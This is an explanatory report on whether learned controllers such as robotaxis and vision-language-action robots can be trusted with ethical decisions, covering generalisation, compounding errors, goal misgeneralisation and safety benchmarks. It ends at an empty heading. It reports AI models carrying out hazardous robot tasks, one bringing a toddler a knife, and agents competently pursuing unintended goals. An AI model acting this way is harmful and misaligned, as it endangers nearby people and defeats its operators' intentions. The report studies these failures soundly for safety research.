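# Whether learned controllers can be trusted with ethical decisions

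## Learned controllers and the ethical decisions they make

A learned controller is a neural network that chooses a machine's actions while the machine operates, and whose behaviour comes from training instead of a programmer's rules. Such networks steer robotaxis, move robot arms, guide some weapons and run software agents that send messages or change files for people. Some of their choices put people at risk or determine which of several people will be harmed. Engineers, philosophers and regulators disagree about whether networks should make those choices, and much of the disagreement depends on technical facts about how networks learn.

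### How a network becomes a controller

A controller takes in observations and puts out actions, and the function that links the two is its policy. Controllers are much older than neural networks. A thermostat, for example, reads the temperature and has a simple policy of turning a heater on below 19 degrees and off above 21. Most robots still follow fixed programs or a remote operator through narrow, repetitive tasks, according to *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026), written for the AI laboratory Google DeepMind.

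Hand-written rules run out when the observation is a camera image. Nobody can write down which arrangements of a million pixels amount to a child about to step off the kerb. A neural network gets round the difficulty because it is a very general formula with a great many adjustable numbers, its weights. With θ for all the weights together, *o* for the observation and *a* for the action, the policy is

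$$a = \pi_\theta(o)$$

The network consists of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies each input by a weight, adds the products, applies a fixed function to the total and passes the result to the next layer. Changing the weights can change the action the network produces for the same image. Training searches for weights that produce good actions by some measure, which the engineers have to choose.

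In imitation learning the measure is closeness to recorded behaviour. Given pairs of observations and the actions a person took, the training algorithm looks for weights that make the total error small:

$$L(\theta) = \sum_i \lVert \pi_\theta(o_i) - a_i \rVert^2$$

The training algorithm calculates, usually by back-propagation, whether a slight increase in each weight would raise or lower the error. It then moves each weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, and repeats. Robot makers use the same method today. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots* describes how a person steers the robot through a task hundreds of times by remote control, and engineers then train a model on the recordings.

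Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations. The engineers write a numerical reward, the controller acts by trial, and the algorithm strengthens whatever tended to raise the score. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes the aim as a policy that maximises expected reward, which in symbols is

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t r_t\right]$$

where *r* is the reward at each moment *t*. A simulated car might earn one point for each metre of progress and lose 1,000 for a collision. After many thousands of attempts it brakes for obstacles, although nobody ever showed it how. Somebody did choose the 1,000, though.

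### ALVINN

Carnegie Mellon University developed an early learned controller for a road vehicle. In 1988, Pomerleau's *ALVINN* described a small network that learned from 1,200 computer-drawn pictures of roads and then steered a converted Chevrolet van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. By 1991 the network was learning from a human driver instead, and Pomerleau's *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* described the method in enough detail to follow step by step.

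The network's input was a camera image shrunk to 30 by 32 pixels, or 960 numbers. These fed five hidden units, which fed thirty output units ranging from sharp left to sharp right, for a total of 4,950 connections. While a person drove the van at about four miles an hour, back-propagation adjusted the weights for each image so that output activity peaked at the person's steering direction and fell off on either side. After roughly five minutes of training, the network could drive by itself at up to 20 miles an hour, the van's top speed, including on parts of the road it had not encountered in training.

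Training the network only to copy a human driver would have failed, because a competent driver stays in the middle of the road and the recording holds no examples of getting back there after a mistake. Imitation learning still has this problem. Pomerleau used software to create the missing examples. It shifted each image sideways to make fourteen more, as though the van had strayed, and corrected the steering direction for each one. Long straight stretches were also a hazard, since a network that saw nothing else for a while would "forget" curves and learn to steer straight ahead. The program therefore kept a store of 200 scenes and, as new ones arrived, mostly discarded those the network already handled best.

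### Learned controllers in late 2026

Robotaxis now carry passengers with nobody at the wheel, and neural networks do much of the driving. In factories, the newest example is Gemini Robotics 2.5. Parada (2026) introduced it in *Gemini Robotics 2.5* as Google DeepMind's most capable vision-language-action model, a large network that turns camera images and a spoken or written instruction into robot movements. In a trial on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, a humanoid robot picked metal brackets out of bulk bins and sorted them into the order the line needed, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). A second model kept track of the job while Gemini Robotics 2.5 moved the arms and hands. The success rate was 96%, but Google did not disclose the number of attempts, so it is hard to know how reliable the figure is.

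General-purpose language models can also drive a robot, though they were not built for it. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) tested several of them on ten household and industrial tasks, using a simulated humanoid with 29 joints. Each model practised each task five times, then attempted it in ten new scenes, keeping only the notes and code it had written. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did best, succeeding in 61 of 100 episodes. Performance varied greatly between tasks. Every model walked the robot to its goal in every navigation episode, but in 90 attempts to load a dishwasher, only five dishes ended up in the rack.

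### Ordinary risks and rare dilemmas

In this report, a controller makes a decision whenever it selects one action where it could have selected another. A decision is ethically weighty if it imposes, shifts or withholds serious harm or benefit to people. The best-known example is the trolley problem, a thought experiment in which a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Driverless cars made the problem famous outside philosophy. *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems* (Charisi, Dennis and colleagues, 2017) grants that choosing whose death to avoid is difficult, but doubts that it is the most important problem and warns against confusing it with the much larger task of getting machines to behave acceptably.

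Most of the ethical decisions that learned controllers make are small. Nallur's examples include traffic lights that adjust their own timing, hospital machines that recommend a treatment and emergency vehicles that choose a hospital. A crossing time that suits the traffic, for instance, may be too short for someone with a walking frame. Nallur also reports that many researchers who build ethics into machines test their work on dilemmas. That seems a poor fit, since none of these examples is a dilemma in the philosopher's sense, and a machine could answer the trolley problem well and still set crossing times that are too short.

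The link between the two sorts of case is clearest in an argument about crashes. Goodall (2014), in *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes*, begins from the claim that even a perfect automated car will sometimes crash. A car waiting at a red light with queued vehicles on every side cannot escape a distracted truck driver coming up behind, however good its sensors are. If some crashes are unavoidable, and the car can choose among ways of crashing, then some of its choices distribute injuries among people. To rank the options it needs something like this sum, in which *X* stands for the possible outcomes of one manoeuvre, *s* for the severity of an outcome and *P* for its probability:

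$$f(X) = \sum_{x \in X} s(x)\,P(x \mid X)$$

Goodall applies the formula to a bus that swerves into the car's lane on a two-lane bridge. The car can drive off the bridge (a certain, severe crash for the car only), hit the bus head-on (a moderate crash for both), or try to squeeze past, which ends in a severe crash for both unless the bus corrects its course. The formula can rank these options, but it doesn't settle whose injuries count, as some invented numbers show. Suppose a severe crash counts 10 for each person involved and a moderate one 4, the car and the bus each carry one person, and there is a 90% chance that the bus stays in the wrong lane. Driving off the bridge then scores 10, the head-on crash 8 and squeezing past 18, so the car should take the head-on crash. With five passengers also on the bus, the head-on crash scores 28 and the car should drive off the bridge. If the severity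 function counts only the car's occupant, the head-on crash scores 4 and is the best option however many people are on the bus.

Estimating the probabilities is a hard engineering problem, but the moral question is how to choose *s*, and Goodall's examples show how easily a reasonable-looking choice goes wrong. If a car that minimises injury must hit one of two motorcyclists, it will aim for the one wearing a helmet. Many people would call that unfair because it punishes the rider who took precautions.

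Goodall wrote about the seconds before a crash, but the formula also applies when no crash is near. Take a car overtaking a cyclist. A gap of one and a half metres is safer than a gap of one metre, but passengers sometimes have to wait a few seconds behind the cyclist for it. Suppose (the figures are again invented) that the wide gap leads to one collision in ten million passes and the narrow gap to three. No single pass looks like a moral choice, but a fleet that makes fifty million passes a year will hit about five cyclists with the wide gap and fifteen with the narrow one. The choice of gap therefore determines how much danger cyclists bear for the convenience of passengers. Cars meet cyclists far more often than they meet swerving buses, so most of the ethics of driving probably lies in routine choices like this one.

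Goodall assumed that a programmer would write the crash logic months or years ahead. With a learned controller, there may be no line of code that holds the severity function. Under reinforcement learning, the reward sets the trade-off. A car that earns one point a metre and loses 1,000 for a collision gains, on average, by accepting any risk below one in a thousand for an extra metre, which would be unacceptable on a public road. Under imitation learning, the network copies the trade-offs of the recorded drivers, so if they squeezed past cyclists, it will too. Goodall recognised this danger, since people sometimes save themselves at a stranger's expense, for instance by pushing another car into oncoming traffic, and a network that copies them learns their behaviour rather than their moral judgments. A manufacturer could also hide a preference for its own customers in the weights, where only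 long-run crash statistics would reveal it. Goodall therefore proposed starting with openly agreed rules, such as preferring damage to property over injury, and later adding a network trained on crashes that people had scored for ethics, with the rules still in force as limits.

### Machines that affect people and machines that reason about ethics

The philosopher James Moor's classification of machines helps to separate the ability to make a moral decision from the ability to reason morally. An ethical-impact agent is any machine whose operation affects people for better or worse, whether or not anyone intended the effect. An implicit ethical agent has safety designed in, like a lift door that reopens when it touches an arm. An explicit ethical agent works through moral considerations and acts on the result, and a full ethical agent would also have consciousness and free will. A machine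 can be of more than one kind.

A neural network that drives a car is an ethical-impact agent whenever it overtakes a cyclist. It may also be an implicit ethical agent if its engineers chose the training data and reward carefully. It doesn't need any representation of fairness or harm to be either kind of agent, and its choices are just as serious without one.

Language models complicate the scheme, because they can discuss ethics fluently and also move a robot. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026) tested five Claude models from the AI company Anthropic in six everyday situations, first as written questions and then with the model controlling a simulated robot. The models nearly always responded well in writing. When controlling the robot, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and one, Haiku 5.5, brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs.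 The researchers designed the situations to provoke failures, so that figure doesn't estimate how often this would happen in a home. But the results do show that a model's sound answers about a situation are weak evidence of how it will act in that situation.

Sometimes the important ethical decision is whether to refuse a request, even when the request poses no moral dilemma. Downing (2026), in *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time*, reported experiments in which robot arms controlled by OpenAI and Anthropic models went ahead with nearly every hazardous request, including stabbing a baby doll and mixing chemicals. The experiments used no tricks to get around the models' safeguards.

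### Trust, and three properties that bear on it

Trust in a controller means reliance that evidence justifies. A passenger who falls asleep in a robotaxi relies on it, but that reliance is justified only if there is good evidence that the car behaves acceptably on similar roads. Trust of this kind requires a stated task, stated conditions and grounds for expecting acceptable conduct in them, but not the expectation of good will that is part of trust between friends. The same network may therefore deserve trust on a dry motorway but not on a school street at night. People can also rely on a controller less than the evidence justifies. Refusing one that is safer than a human driver leads to avoidable injuries, which is why Charisi and colleagues want machines open enough to inspection for society to place "the right amount of trust" in them.

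Three properties of neural networks make the evidence hard to get, and even a network as small as ALVINN had all of them to some degree. One is how networks generalise, meaning how far behaviour learned on training cases carries over to others. When Pomerleau trained ALVINN on drawn roads that curved less than the real one, a sharp bend confused it. Similarly, a robotaxi that behaves well in the situations engineers have tested may not behave well in others.

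Learned controllers are also opaque, meaning that there is no reliable way to know why a network produced a given output. Pomerleau could print the weights of five hidden units as pictures and recognise detectors for the lines on the road. Nobody can read a network with billions of weights that way, so people have to ask whether it is acceptable to rely on a decision about someone's safety that no one can explain.

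Networks also depend heavily on their training data. The 1988 network had units that responded to whole roads after training on roads of a single width, but units that responded to a road's edge after training on roads of many widths. Pomerleau wrote that "the data, not the programmer" determined which features mattered. He counted this as an advantage, and it was one for finding a road. When the controller also determines how much room a cyclist gets, someone has to ask whose habits the data contain, which situations they leave out, and how much a small change in the data would alter the machine's behavior.

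## How far a controller's behaviour carries over to new situations

### What a test score guarantees

Engineers usually judge a learned controller by its score on cases that they kept out of training. Suppose it chooses an unacceptable action in 100 of 10,000 such cases, an error rate of 1%. Its true error rate, over all the situations from which the engineers drew the cases, may be higher, because the sample may have been a lucky one. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in statistics, limits how misleading a sample is likely to be. Write *p̂* for the measured error rate, *p* for the true one and *n* for the number of test cases. Then the probability that the two rates differ by ε or more is at most

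$$P\left(|\hat{p} - p| \ge \varepsilon\right) \le 2\exp(-2n\varepsilon^2)$$

With 10,000 cases, the right-hand side is 0.05 when ε is about 0.0136, so the engineers can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 2.4%. The inequality gives a loose bound when errors are rare, and an exact calculation for this example gives about 1.2%. The inequality holds for any network, however large or opaque, so testing can justify some trust in a controller that nobody understands.

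A test score bounds a controller's performance in use only under strict conditions. The engineers must fix the controller before the test, since a controller tuned on the test cases will score better on them than on new cases. The cases must also be independent, so 10,000 video frames from one drive provide far less evidence than frames from 10,000 separate drives. Most importantly, the cases must come from the same distribution as the situations in which people will use the controller. A score from dry summer roads gives no bound on performance in snow. Researchers call such a difference between testing or training and actual use a distribution shift. A network trained on dry roads still outputs an action for a snowy one, and nothing prevents the controller from taking that action unless separate software flags the image as unfamiliar.

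Even when new cases resemble the test cases, an average score can hide failures in the cases that matter most. Suppose one case in 1,000 puts someone at serious risk. A test of 10,000 cases would contain about ten of them. A controller that fails all ten and gets everything else right scores 99.9%, and it could fail another 80 harmless cases and still score above 99%.

Scoring the ten weighty cases separately is of limited help, because a controller that fails one weighty case in four would still pass all ten about once in every eighteen tests. Estimating the failure rate on weighty cases to within one percentage point requires about 18,400 of them by Hoeffding's inequality, which means more than 18 million test cases at their natural frequency. Engineers can instead stage weighty cases on a test track or in simulation, but then the guarantee covers only the staged cases, which someone has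 to think of first. A child running into the road is easy to think of, but the choice of how much room to give a cyclist is harder because it looks like ordinary driving.

### Why small errors grow

A controller can cause its own distribution shift, even on a road where nothing has changed, because its actions help determine the input it gets next. By contrast, when a program mislabels a photograph, the mistake doesn't affect which photograph it gets next. If a car steers slightly too far left, its camera shows one of the off-centre views that Pomerleau had to create with software because good driving supplies so few. The network is then more likely to make another mistake, which takes the car somewhere still less familiar.

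Ross and Bagnell worked out how bad this can get, and Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, restated the result. Let ε now be the probability that the network departs from the expert's action in the situations the expert meets, let *T* be the number of steps in the task, and let each bad step cost at most 1. If *J* is the expected total cost, π the learned policy and π* the expert's, then

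$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

The square arises because the network has a chance of up to ε of making its first mistake at each of *T* steps, and in the worst case it also gets every later step wrong.

Suppose a controller acts ten times a second for 100 seconds, so that *T* is 1,000 steps, and its error rate ε on the expert's recordings is one in 10,000. On those recordings, it makes a mistake in one run out of ten. When it is in control, it may spend up to εT², or 100, of the 1,000 steps in trouble on average. If the task lasts ten times as long, εT² is 10,000, which is every step of the run, so the bound no longer rules anything out. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) therefore limits how much worse than the expert the controller can do to the smaller of *T* and εT², and attributes the square to a learner's inability to get back on track after a mistake.

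Ross and colleagues proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. The expert first demonstrates the task and the engineers train a network on the recordings. The network then takes control, and the expert states the right action for each situation the network gets into. The engineers add these answers to the data, retrain and repeat. The recordings gradually come to include the network's own mistakes and the way out of them. The bound becomes

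$$J(\pi) \le J(\pi^*) + u\,\varepsilon T$$

where ε is now the error rate in the situations the network itself reaches, and *u* is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If the expert needs ten steps to recover, *u* is about 10. With the same error rate as before, the 1,000-step task has at most about one bad step on average and the 10,000-step task about ten.

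How much the new bound improves on the old one depends on *u*. If a mistake can't be undone, *u* may be as large as *T*, in which case the new bound is no better. A car that drifts towards the kerb can steer back, but nothing can undo hitting a pedestrian. The improved guarantee is therefore weakest for the most serious errors, unless training on the corrective data keeps the car from getting close to them.

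The difference was clear in two video games. In the racing game Super Tux Kart, a simple controller learned to steer from a human player on a track floating in space, where a bad turn meant falling off. When it trained only on the human's laps, adding more laps didn't help, because they were nearly all alike and rarely included a recovery. With DAgger, the kart almost never fell after five rounds of training and never fell after fifteen. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The imitator had no example of standing right up against one, so it often got stuck there, even when it was trained on more recordings of the expert.

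Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that a network's shortfall relative to the expert doesn't have to grow quadratically with the number of steps, *T*. They considered a network trained with the logarithmic loss, which penalises it more the less probability it gave to the expert's action, so confident mistakes are penalised heavily. The shortfall grows only in proportion to *T* if the expert always does the same thing in the same situation, the same network acts at every step, and some setting of its weights could match the expert exactly. Without further assumptions, asking the expert for corrections can't improve on this.

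That result suits a choice among a few buttons or words better than a steering angle, which a network can approximate but hardly ever match exactly. Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) proved in *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* that, for continuous actions, errors can grow exponentially with the length of the task. If an error grows by 5% at every step, one millimetre becomes about 13 centimetres after 100 steps. Their result holds even for some machines that settle by themselves after a disturbance, and even when the expert being imitated behaves smoothly and predictably.

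The proof uses two machines, each with its own expert. Each expert's corrections keep its own machine steady but would make the other one unstable, and the recordings don't show which machine the learner has. Doing nothing would be safe on both, but it wouldn't imitate either expert. A smooth imitator whose actions depend only on the current situation will therefore destabilise one of the machines, where its small errors multiply. When Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a machine of this sort, doing nothing eventually worked better than any of the learned policies.

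These are worst cases, and robot makers already use methods that avoid many of them. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues, 2025) analyses two of these methods. In action chunking, the network predicts a sequence of actions and the machine carries out several before the network receives a new observation, which gives the network fewer chances to react badly to its own errors. This prevents errors from growing exponentially in machines that settle by themselves, such as an arm whose built-in motor controllers hold it to a commanded position. For other machines, engineers can add small random disturbances while the expert demonstrates, so that the recordings include the expert's corrections. The expert doesn't have to return to label the network's mistakes.

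Chunking adds risk when people are nearby, because the machine doesn't respond to anything new until the chunk ends. In *HAF-VLA* (Gu, Hou and colleagues, 2026), for example, a humanoid robot carried out 40 steps before its network selected new actions. If a toddler wandered into its path during those steps, a separate safety system would have to react.

### Different policies with the same score

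Even a network that matches the expert in every training case can have learned something the engineers didn't intend. Suppose that every road worker in a set of recordings wore an orange jacket. A policy of slowing down for people near the road would fit the recordings perfectly, but so would a policy of slowing down for orange jackets. The two policies would also get the same test score if the test cases came from the same roads. If a worker took the jacket off, only the first policy would make the car slow down.

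Shortcut learning is reliance on a feature, like the jacket, that accompanies the right answer in the training data without being the reason for it. Networks often take shortcuts because a shortcut can be easier to learn than the feature that matters. The wider problem is underspecification, in which several policies score equally well on the available data and something the engineers didn't choose, such as the random weights at the start of training, determines which one they get. Two copies of a controller trained from different random starts may therefore score the same but treat the worker without a jacket differently.

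In *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026) show how poorly a model's score in one setting can predict its behaviour in another. They gave a small language model, Gemma 3 1B, multiple-choice science questions labelled either A or B. They first trained it to behave about half the time as "Alice", who answers A questions correctly and refuses B questions, and otherwise as "Bob", who does the reverse. They then used reinforcement learning on A questions only. Accuracy on A questions rose from 0.40 to 0.63, while accuracy on B questions fell from 0.40 to zero, although the questions were identical apart from the label. The model could still answer B questions, but the training had selected Alice's behaviour, which includes refusing them.

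A short calculation shows why training doesn't settle a tie on the merits. Suppose a model behaves according to policy *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, that policy *i* earns an average reward *r*ᵢ in training, and that the model as a whole earns *r̄*. If reinforcement learning adjusts only the probabilities, which the model computes from one adjustable score per policy, then the ratio between two policies changes at the rate

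$$\frac{d}{dt}\log\frac{w_i}{w_j} = w_i(r_i - \bar{r}) - w_j(r_j - \bar{r})$$

Policies with less than the highest reward eventually disappear. If policies *i* and *j* tie for the highest reward, the right-hand side becomes (*w*ᵢ − *w*ⱼ)(*r*ᵢ − *r̄*), which is positive whenever *i* started out more likely. Training therefore widens the lead of the more likely policy, regardless of how the two would behave in other situations.

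Barzdukas and colleagues deliberately put the failure into their model, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary training produces such a failure. But they got the same pattern with other models and with two different kinds of test in place of the artificial labels. In another version, they marked questions with years. Training on questions marked 2025 left the model underperforming on those marked 2026, and training on 2026 did not improve its performance on 2027. A developer who retrained such a model every year would see good results on the latest data each time, but the model would still fail on the next year's.

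### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

Some failures in unfamiliar situations are obvious because the machine stalls or flails. Goal misgeneralisation is harder to spot because the controller still acts competently, but in pursuit of a goal the engineers didn't intend. This can happen when the intended and unintended goals led to the same behaviour during training.

The best-known example comes from the early 2020s and uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent by reinforcement learning to collect a coin, which in training always lay at the far right end of the level. When they moved the coin elsewhere, the agent still jumped over the obstacles and dodged the enemies, but it often ran past the coin to the end of the level. The reward was correct, since the agent earned it only for collecting the coin. But in training the agent had always reached the coin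 by going to the end of the level, so it couldn't learn from the reward which of the two was the goal.

Suppose a delivery robot is trained only on streets where pedestrians stay on the pavement. It might then earn the same reward for keeping clear of pedestrians as for keeping to the middle of the road. If it learned to keep to the middle, it would drive through the crowd on a street that people share with traffic. Its skill at staying on course would make matters worse, because a less skilled robot might have stopped.

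In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) studied whether one can predict which goal a controller will pursue, using a setting simple enough to study systematically. Their agents moved through eight-by-eight mazes and earned a reward for reaching an object of a given colour and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 108 agents this way, some in one stage and others in two, with a different object in the second stage. Another 190 agents trained with a distracting object in the maze, for a total of 298. The researchers then put each agent into mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first. They used every pair from 24 objects, which gave 276 test environments, and ran each agent 100 times in each.

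The agents had something like consistent preferences between objects, even though nothing in training had taught them how to choose between two. For each agent, Brown and Young could give every object a single score, similar to a chess rating. Excluding near-ties, these scores correctly predicted which object the agent would prefer in about 90% of the pairs they had held back.

Those preferences depended on the training, but the reward alone didn't determine them. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could have learned to look for red things or for crosses. Agents generally relied more on shape than on colour. They relied most on the cross shape and least on black, which was also the colour of the maze walls. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a cross still preferred blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage didn't reward it for them. When the two goals shared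 a feature, the second stage strengthened the agent's preference for that feature and left it with little interest in the second goal's new feature.

To predict all this from the training history alone, the researchers simulated how training would change ten numbers standing for an agent's preferences. (The networks themselves had 4.8 million weights.) In their model, training on one object also raises the value of similar objects. Let φ list the features of the training object and φ′ those of another object, with a 1 for each feature present. For an agent that starts without preferences, the value of the other object relative to the training object is

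$$\frac{v(\phi')}{v(\phi)} = \frac{\phi'^{\top} M \phi}{\phi^{\top} M \phi}$$

where *M* is a table, fitted to the data, of how strongly training on each feature affects each of the others. Putting in the fitted values for a red cross gives a blue cross 63% of the training object's value and a red ring only 25%. An engineer who had thought of the goal as "red" would be in for a surprise.

With 57 fitted parameters for all 298 agents, the model correctly predicted the preferred object in 87.7% of the cases with a clear preference. The figure fell to 79.0% when Brown and Young removed the episodes in which an agent reached neither object. Both percentages come from the data they used to fit the model, which usually makes a model look more accurate than it is on new data. But its errors rose only slightly when they held back a quarter of the training histories, and a version fitted only to agents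 with one training stage still did much better than chance on agents with two.

This is encouraging because it means that generalisation has a structure that people can learn. But the study's conditions were much simpler than a street. It used one type of network, one type of task and a single run for each training history. The researchers also knew in advance that only colour and shape mattered, whereas nobody has a complete list of the features that matter for a robotaxi. Even in the mazes, the predictions were wrong about one time in eight, which would make them a poor basis for deciding whether a machine will keep clear of people.

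### Robots in unfamiliar scenes

Tests of larger robot controllers show which changes cause trouble, at least in simulation. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, June 2026) presents 75 simulated tasks for vision-language-action models. The tasks fall into five groups: grasping objects safely, working with a person, avoiding clutter on a table, avoiding a human hand that holds something, and recognising dangerous instructions. Each group has five tasks at each of three levels of difficulty.

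The researchers trained eight controllers by imitation on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations. A person marked a few key positions for each task, a planning program filled in the movements, and people screened the results. The demonstrations covered only the first two levels of the four physical groups, so the hardest level was new to every controller. Each controller attempted each task ten times with each of three training seeds, for a total of 150 attempts per combination of group and level. Any breach of a safety rule ended the attempt and counted as a failure.

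The table gives the success rates, in per cent, of three of the stronger controllers at the easiest and hardest levels. π0.5 comes from the American company Physical Intelligence and GR00T N1.6 from the chip maker Nvidia. OpenVLA-OFT is an improved version of an openly available academic model.

| Task group | What is new at the hardest level | π0.5 | GR00T N1.6 | OpenVLA-OFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
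| Grasping | Objects lie in unfamiliar orientations | 79 → 35 | 65 → 19 | 50 → 1 |
| Working with a person | Instructions use different words | 85 → 83 | 75 → 73 | 68 → 69 |
| Avoiding clutter | Obstacles have unfamiliar shapes | 58 → 57 | 55 → 53 | 65 → 40 |
| Avoiding a hand | Hand postures and held objects are unfamiliar | 55 → 51 | 51 → 50 | 61 → 43 |

The collapse was mainly in grasping. OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 79% of attempts at the middle level, where objects had moved but kept their usual orientation, and in 1% when the orientation was unfamiliar. A person who can pick up a knife by the handle can still do so when the knife is turned around, so the network had evidently learned something much narrower than how to find the safe part of an object.

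Success held up best in the tasks with a person, but this is probably the least informative result, because the hardest level there changed only the wording of the instructions. It didn't include people who moved or behaved in ways the controllers had never seen. Even so, two of the other controllers succeeded much less often, with VLA-JEPA falling from 81% to 59% and UniVLA from 47% to 22%. The results for avoiding hands are better evidence about safety around people. Two of the three controllers in the table succeeded almost as often with unfamiliar hands as with familiar ones, but that was only about half the time.

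A low success rate doesn't necessarily mean harm. Cui and colleagues found that many failed attempts involved no collision. The robot hesitated, moved back and forth until time ran out, or picked up a similar-looking object by mistake. Collisions can also become more frequent while the success rate stays about the same. When they rearranged the objects on the table, π0.5's success rate fell only from 58.0% to 56.3%, but its collision rate rose from 2.7% to 6.3%.

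The researchers tested two more models on the dangerous instructions, making ten in all. These two didn't move a robot, but classified an action as safe or unsafe from a picture and an instruction. RoboBrain2.0 refused 80% of openly malicious requests, 40% of those with a physical hazard and 20% of those with a subtle trap. RynnBrain-CoP refused 56%, 72% and 36% respectively. A test that used only openly malicious requests would have ranked RoboBrain2.0 higher, even though RynnBrain-CoP refused more of the other two kinds.

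A second simulated test, *ForesightSafety-VLA* (Lyu, Sun and colleagues, 2026), separated changes to the scene, the wording and the image more deliberately. Its 66 basic scenarios include hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps. Changing the layout reduced safety most, and poor lighting or a blocked view also reduced it substantially. Ordinary rewording of the instructions made little difference, which is consistent with the small losses in the human-robot tasks of *LIBERO-Safety*. Instructions that were ambiguous or contained a hidden malicious command were much more dangerous. When the images got worse, the robots often took greater risks before their success rate fell much, so an engineer who watched only the success rate would have noticed the problem late.

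Lyu and colleagues also counted how many successes were unsafe, for example because the robot had passed through a heated area. The share was 12.5% for OpenVLA-OFT, the best of the four controllers they compared in full, and 37.5% for ACT, the worst. In one case, a robot lifted a pot as asked but spent 62% of the time too close to a hazard.

### What broader training can change

If a controller behaves badly in unfamiliar situations, an obvious answer is to train it on more of them. There's good evidence that this works, although how well depends on what the extra data contain.

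The evidence that behaviour carries over is strongest for competence. π0.5 had the highest overall success rate in *LIBERO-Safety*, which Cui and colleagues credit to its training on a mixture of internet data and robot tasks broken into smaller steps. All its demonstrations in one group of tasks curved around obstacles, but it moved straight to the target when the researchers took the obstacles away, so it had learned more than a set of memorised movements. In the tests by Lyu and colleagues, the more capable controllers were generally also safer, both when they succeeded and when they failed, which counts against the idea that weak controllers are at least cautious.

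There is less evidence from real robots. Gu and colleagues compared controllers on six household and industrial tasks with full-sized humanoids, using 120 demonstrations for each task. π0.5, which had already learned from many other robots and tasks, averaged 53.3% of the available points. ACT, a classical imitation method without that earlier training, averaged 25.6%. But Cosmos Policy, which builds on a large model trained to predict video, averaged only 25.0%, partly because it was slow, so broad experience isn't enough by itself. The robots had practised all these tasks, and each average is based on ten attempts per task. The results show that earlier experience can help a robot learn a task, but not that the robot stays safe when the task changes.

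None of these comparisons isolates the effect of breadth, because the controllers also differ in design. Cui and colleagues varied only the number of demonstrations. They trained π0.5 on 50 demonstrations per task and again on 500, then tested it with unfamiliar hands and held objects. With more demonstrations, the collision rate fell from 12.7% to 10.0% and the success rate rose from 48.9% to 51.3%. If each collision rate comes from the usual 150 attempts, the counts are 19 and 15 collisions, a difference that chance could easily produce. A planning program that knew the exact position of everything had no collisions and succeeded 87% of the time, so the tasks were feasible.

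Ten times as many demonstrations of the same tasks thus helped little, just as extra laps by a good driver didn't help the kart. The theory of compounding errors gives a reason. Simchowitz and colleagues proved that plain imitation keeps errors from growing exponentially if the expert's recordings are spread widely enough over the situations around the expert's usual path. A thousand nearly identical recordings don't provide that spread, but a smaller number that include disturbances and recoveries may.

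It is less clear that more varied training gives a controller the right goals. Moving the coin around in training would break the link between reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level, but someone has to notice that link first. More varied training can also add goals. In Brown and Young's maze experiments, agents trained on a greater variety of colours and shapes pursued more kinds of object in new mazes, including combinations they had never been rewarded for.

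## Whether moral judgement learned from examples extends to new cases

A robot that enters an unfamiliar shared street needs steering skills that carry over from its training, and it also has to treat the people there acceptably. Its engineers could write rules for such cases, or train its network on examples of good and bad conduct and hope that it judges new cases well. One school of moral philosophy gives a reason to prefer examples.

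### Why examples might teach what rules cannot

Particularism is the view that no set of general principles captures morality. Its best-known defender, Jonathan Dancy, argues that a fact that counts in favour of an action in one case may count for nothing in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, you have borrowed a book from someone, which is normally a reason to give it back to her. If you then learn that she stole it from the library, you no longer have that reason. A programmer could add an exception for stolen books, but that exception has its own exceptions (she may be about to return the book to the library), and a particularist expects the list of exceptions never to end.

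A system that gives each fact a fixed weight and adds up the weights can't represent Dancy's example, because borrowing the book would add the same amount whether or not she had stolen it. A neural network can represent it with a single hidden unit. Let *x* be 1 if you borrowed the book from her and *y* be 1 if she stole it, with 0 otherwise. The unit

$$h = \max(0,\, x - y)$$

is 1 when borrowing gives you a reason to return the book to her, and 0 in every other case. Nobody has to write this formula, since training can find the weights.

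Training can find them only if the examples include a stolen book. If none does, *y* is 0 in every example and a unit that ignores theft fits the data equally well, just as a rule of slowing down for orange jackets fitted the recordings of road workers. Twenty yes-or-no facts can combine in more than a million ways, and no dataset will cover them all, so the network has to rely on a pattern that connects the cases.

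Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith made a similar argument against particularism in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (2000). People learn what "right" means from a limited number of examples and then apply the word to new ones, which they couldn't do if right actions had no pattern in common. The case for learning therefore depends on morality being too intricate to write down but regular enough to learn from examples. Even if it is, a particular network may have learned some other pattern, and only tests on new cases can show whether it has.

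### Guarini's networks, ETHICS and Delphi

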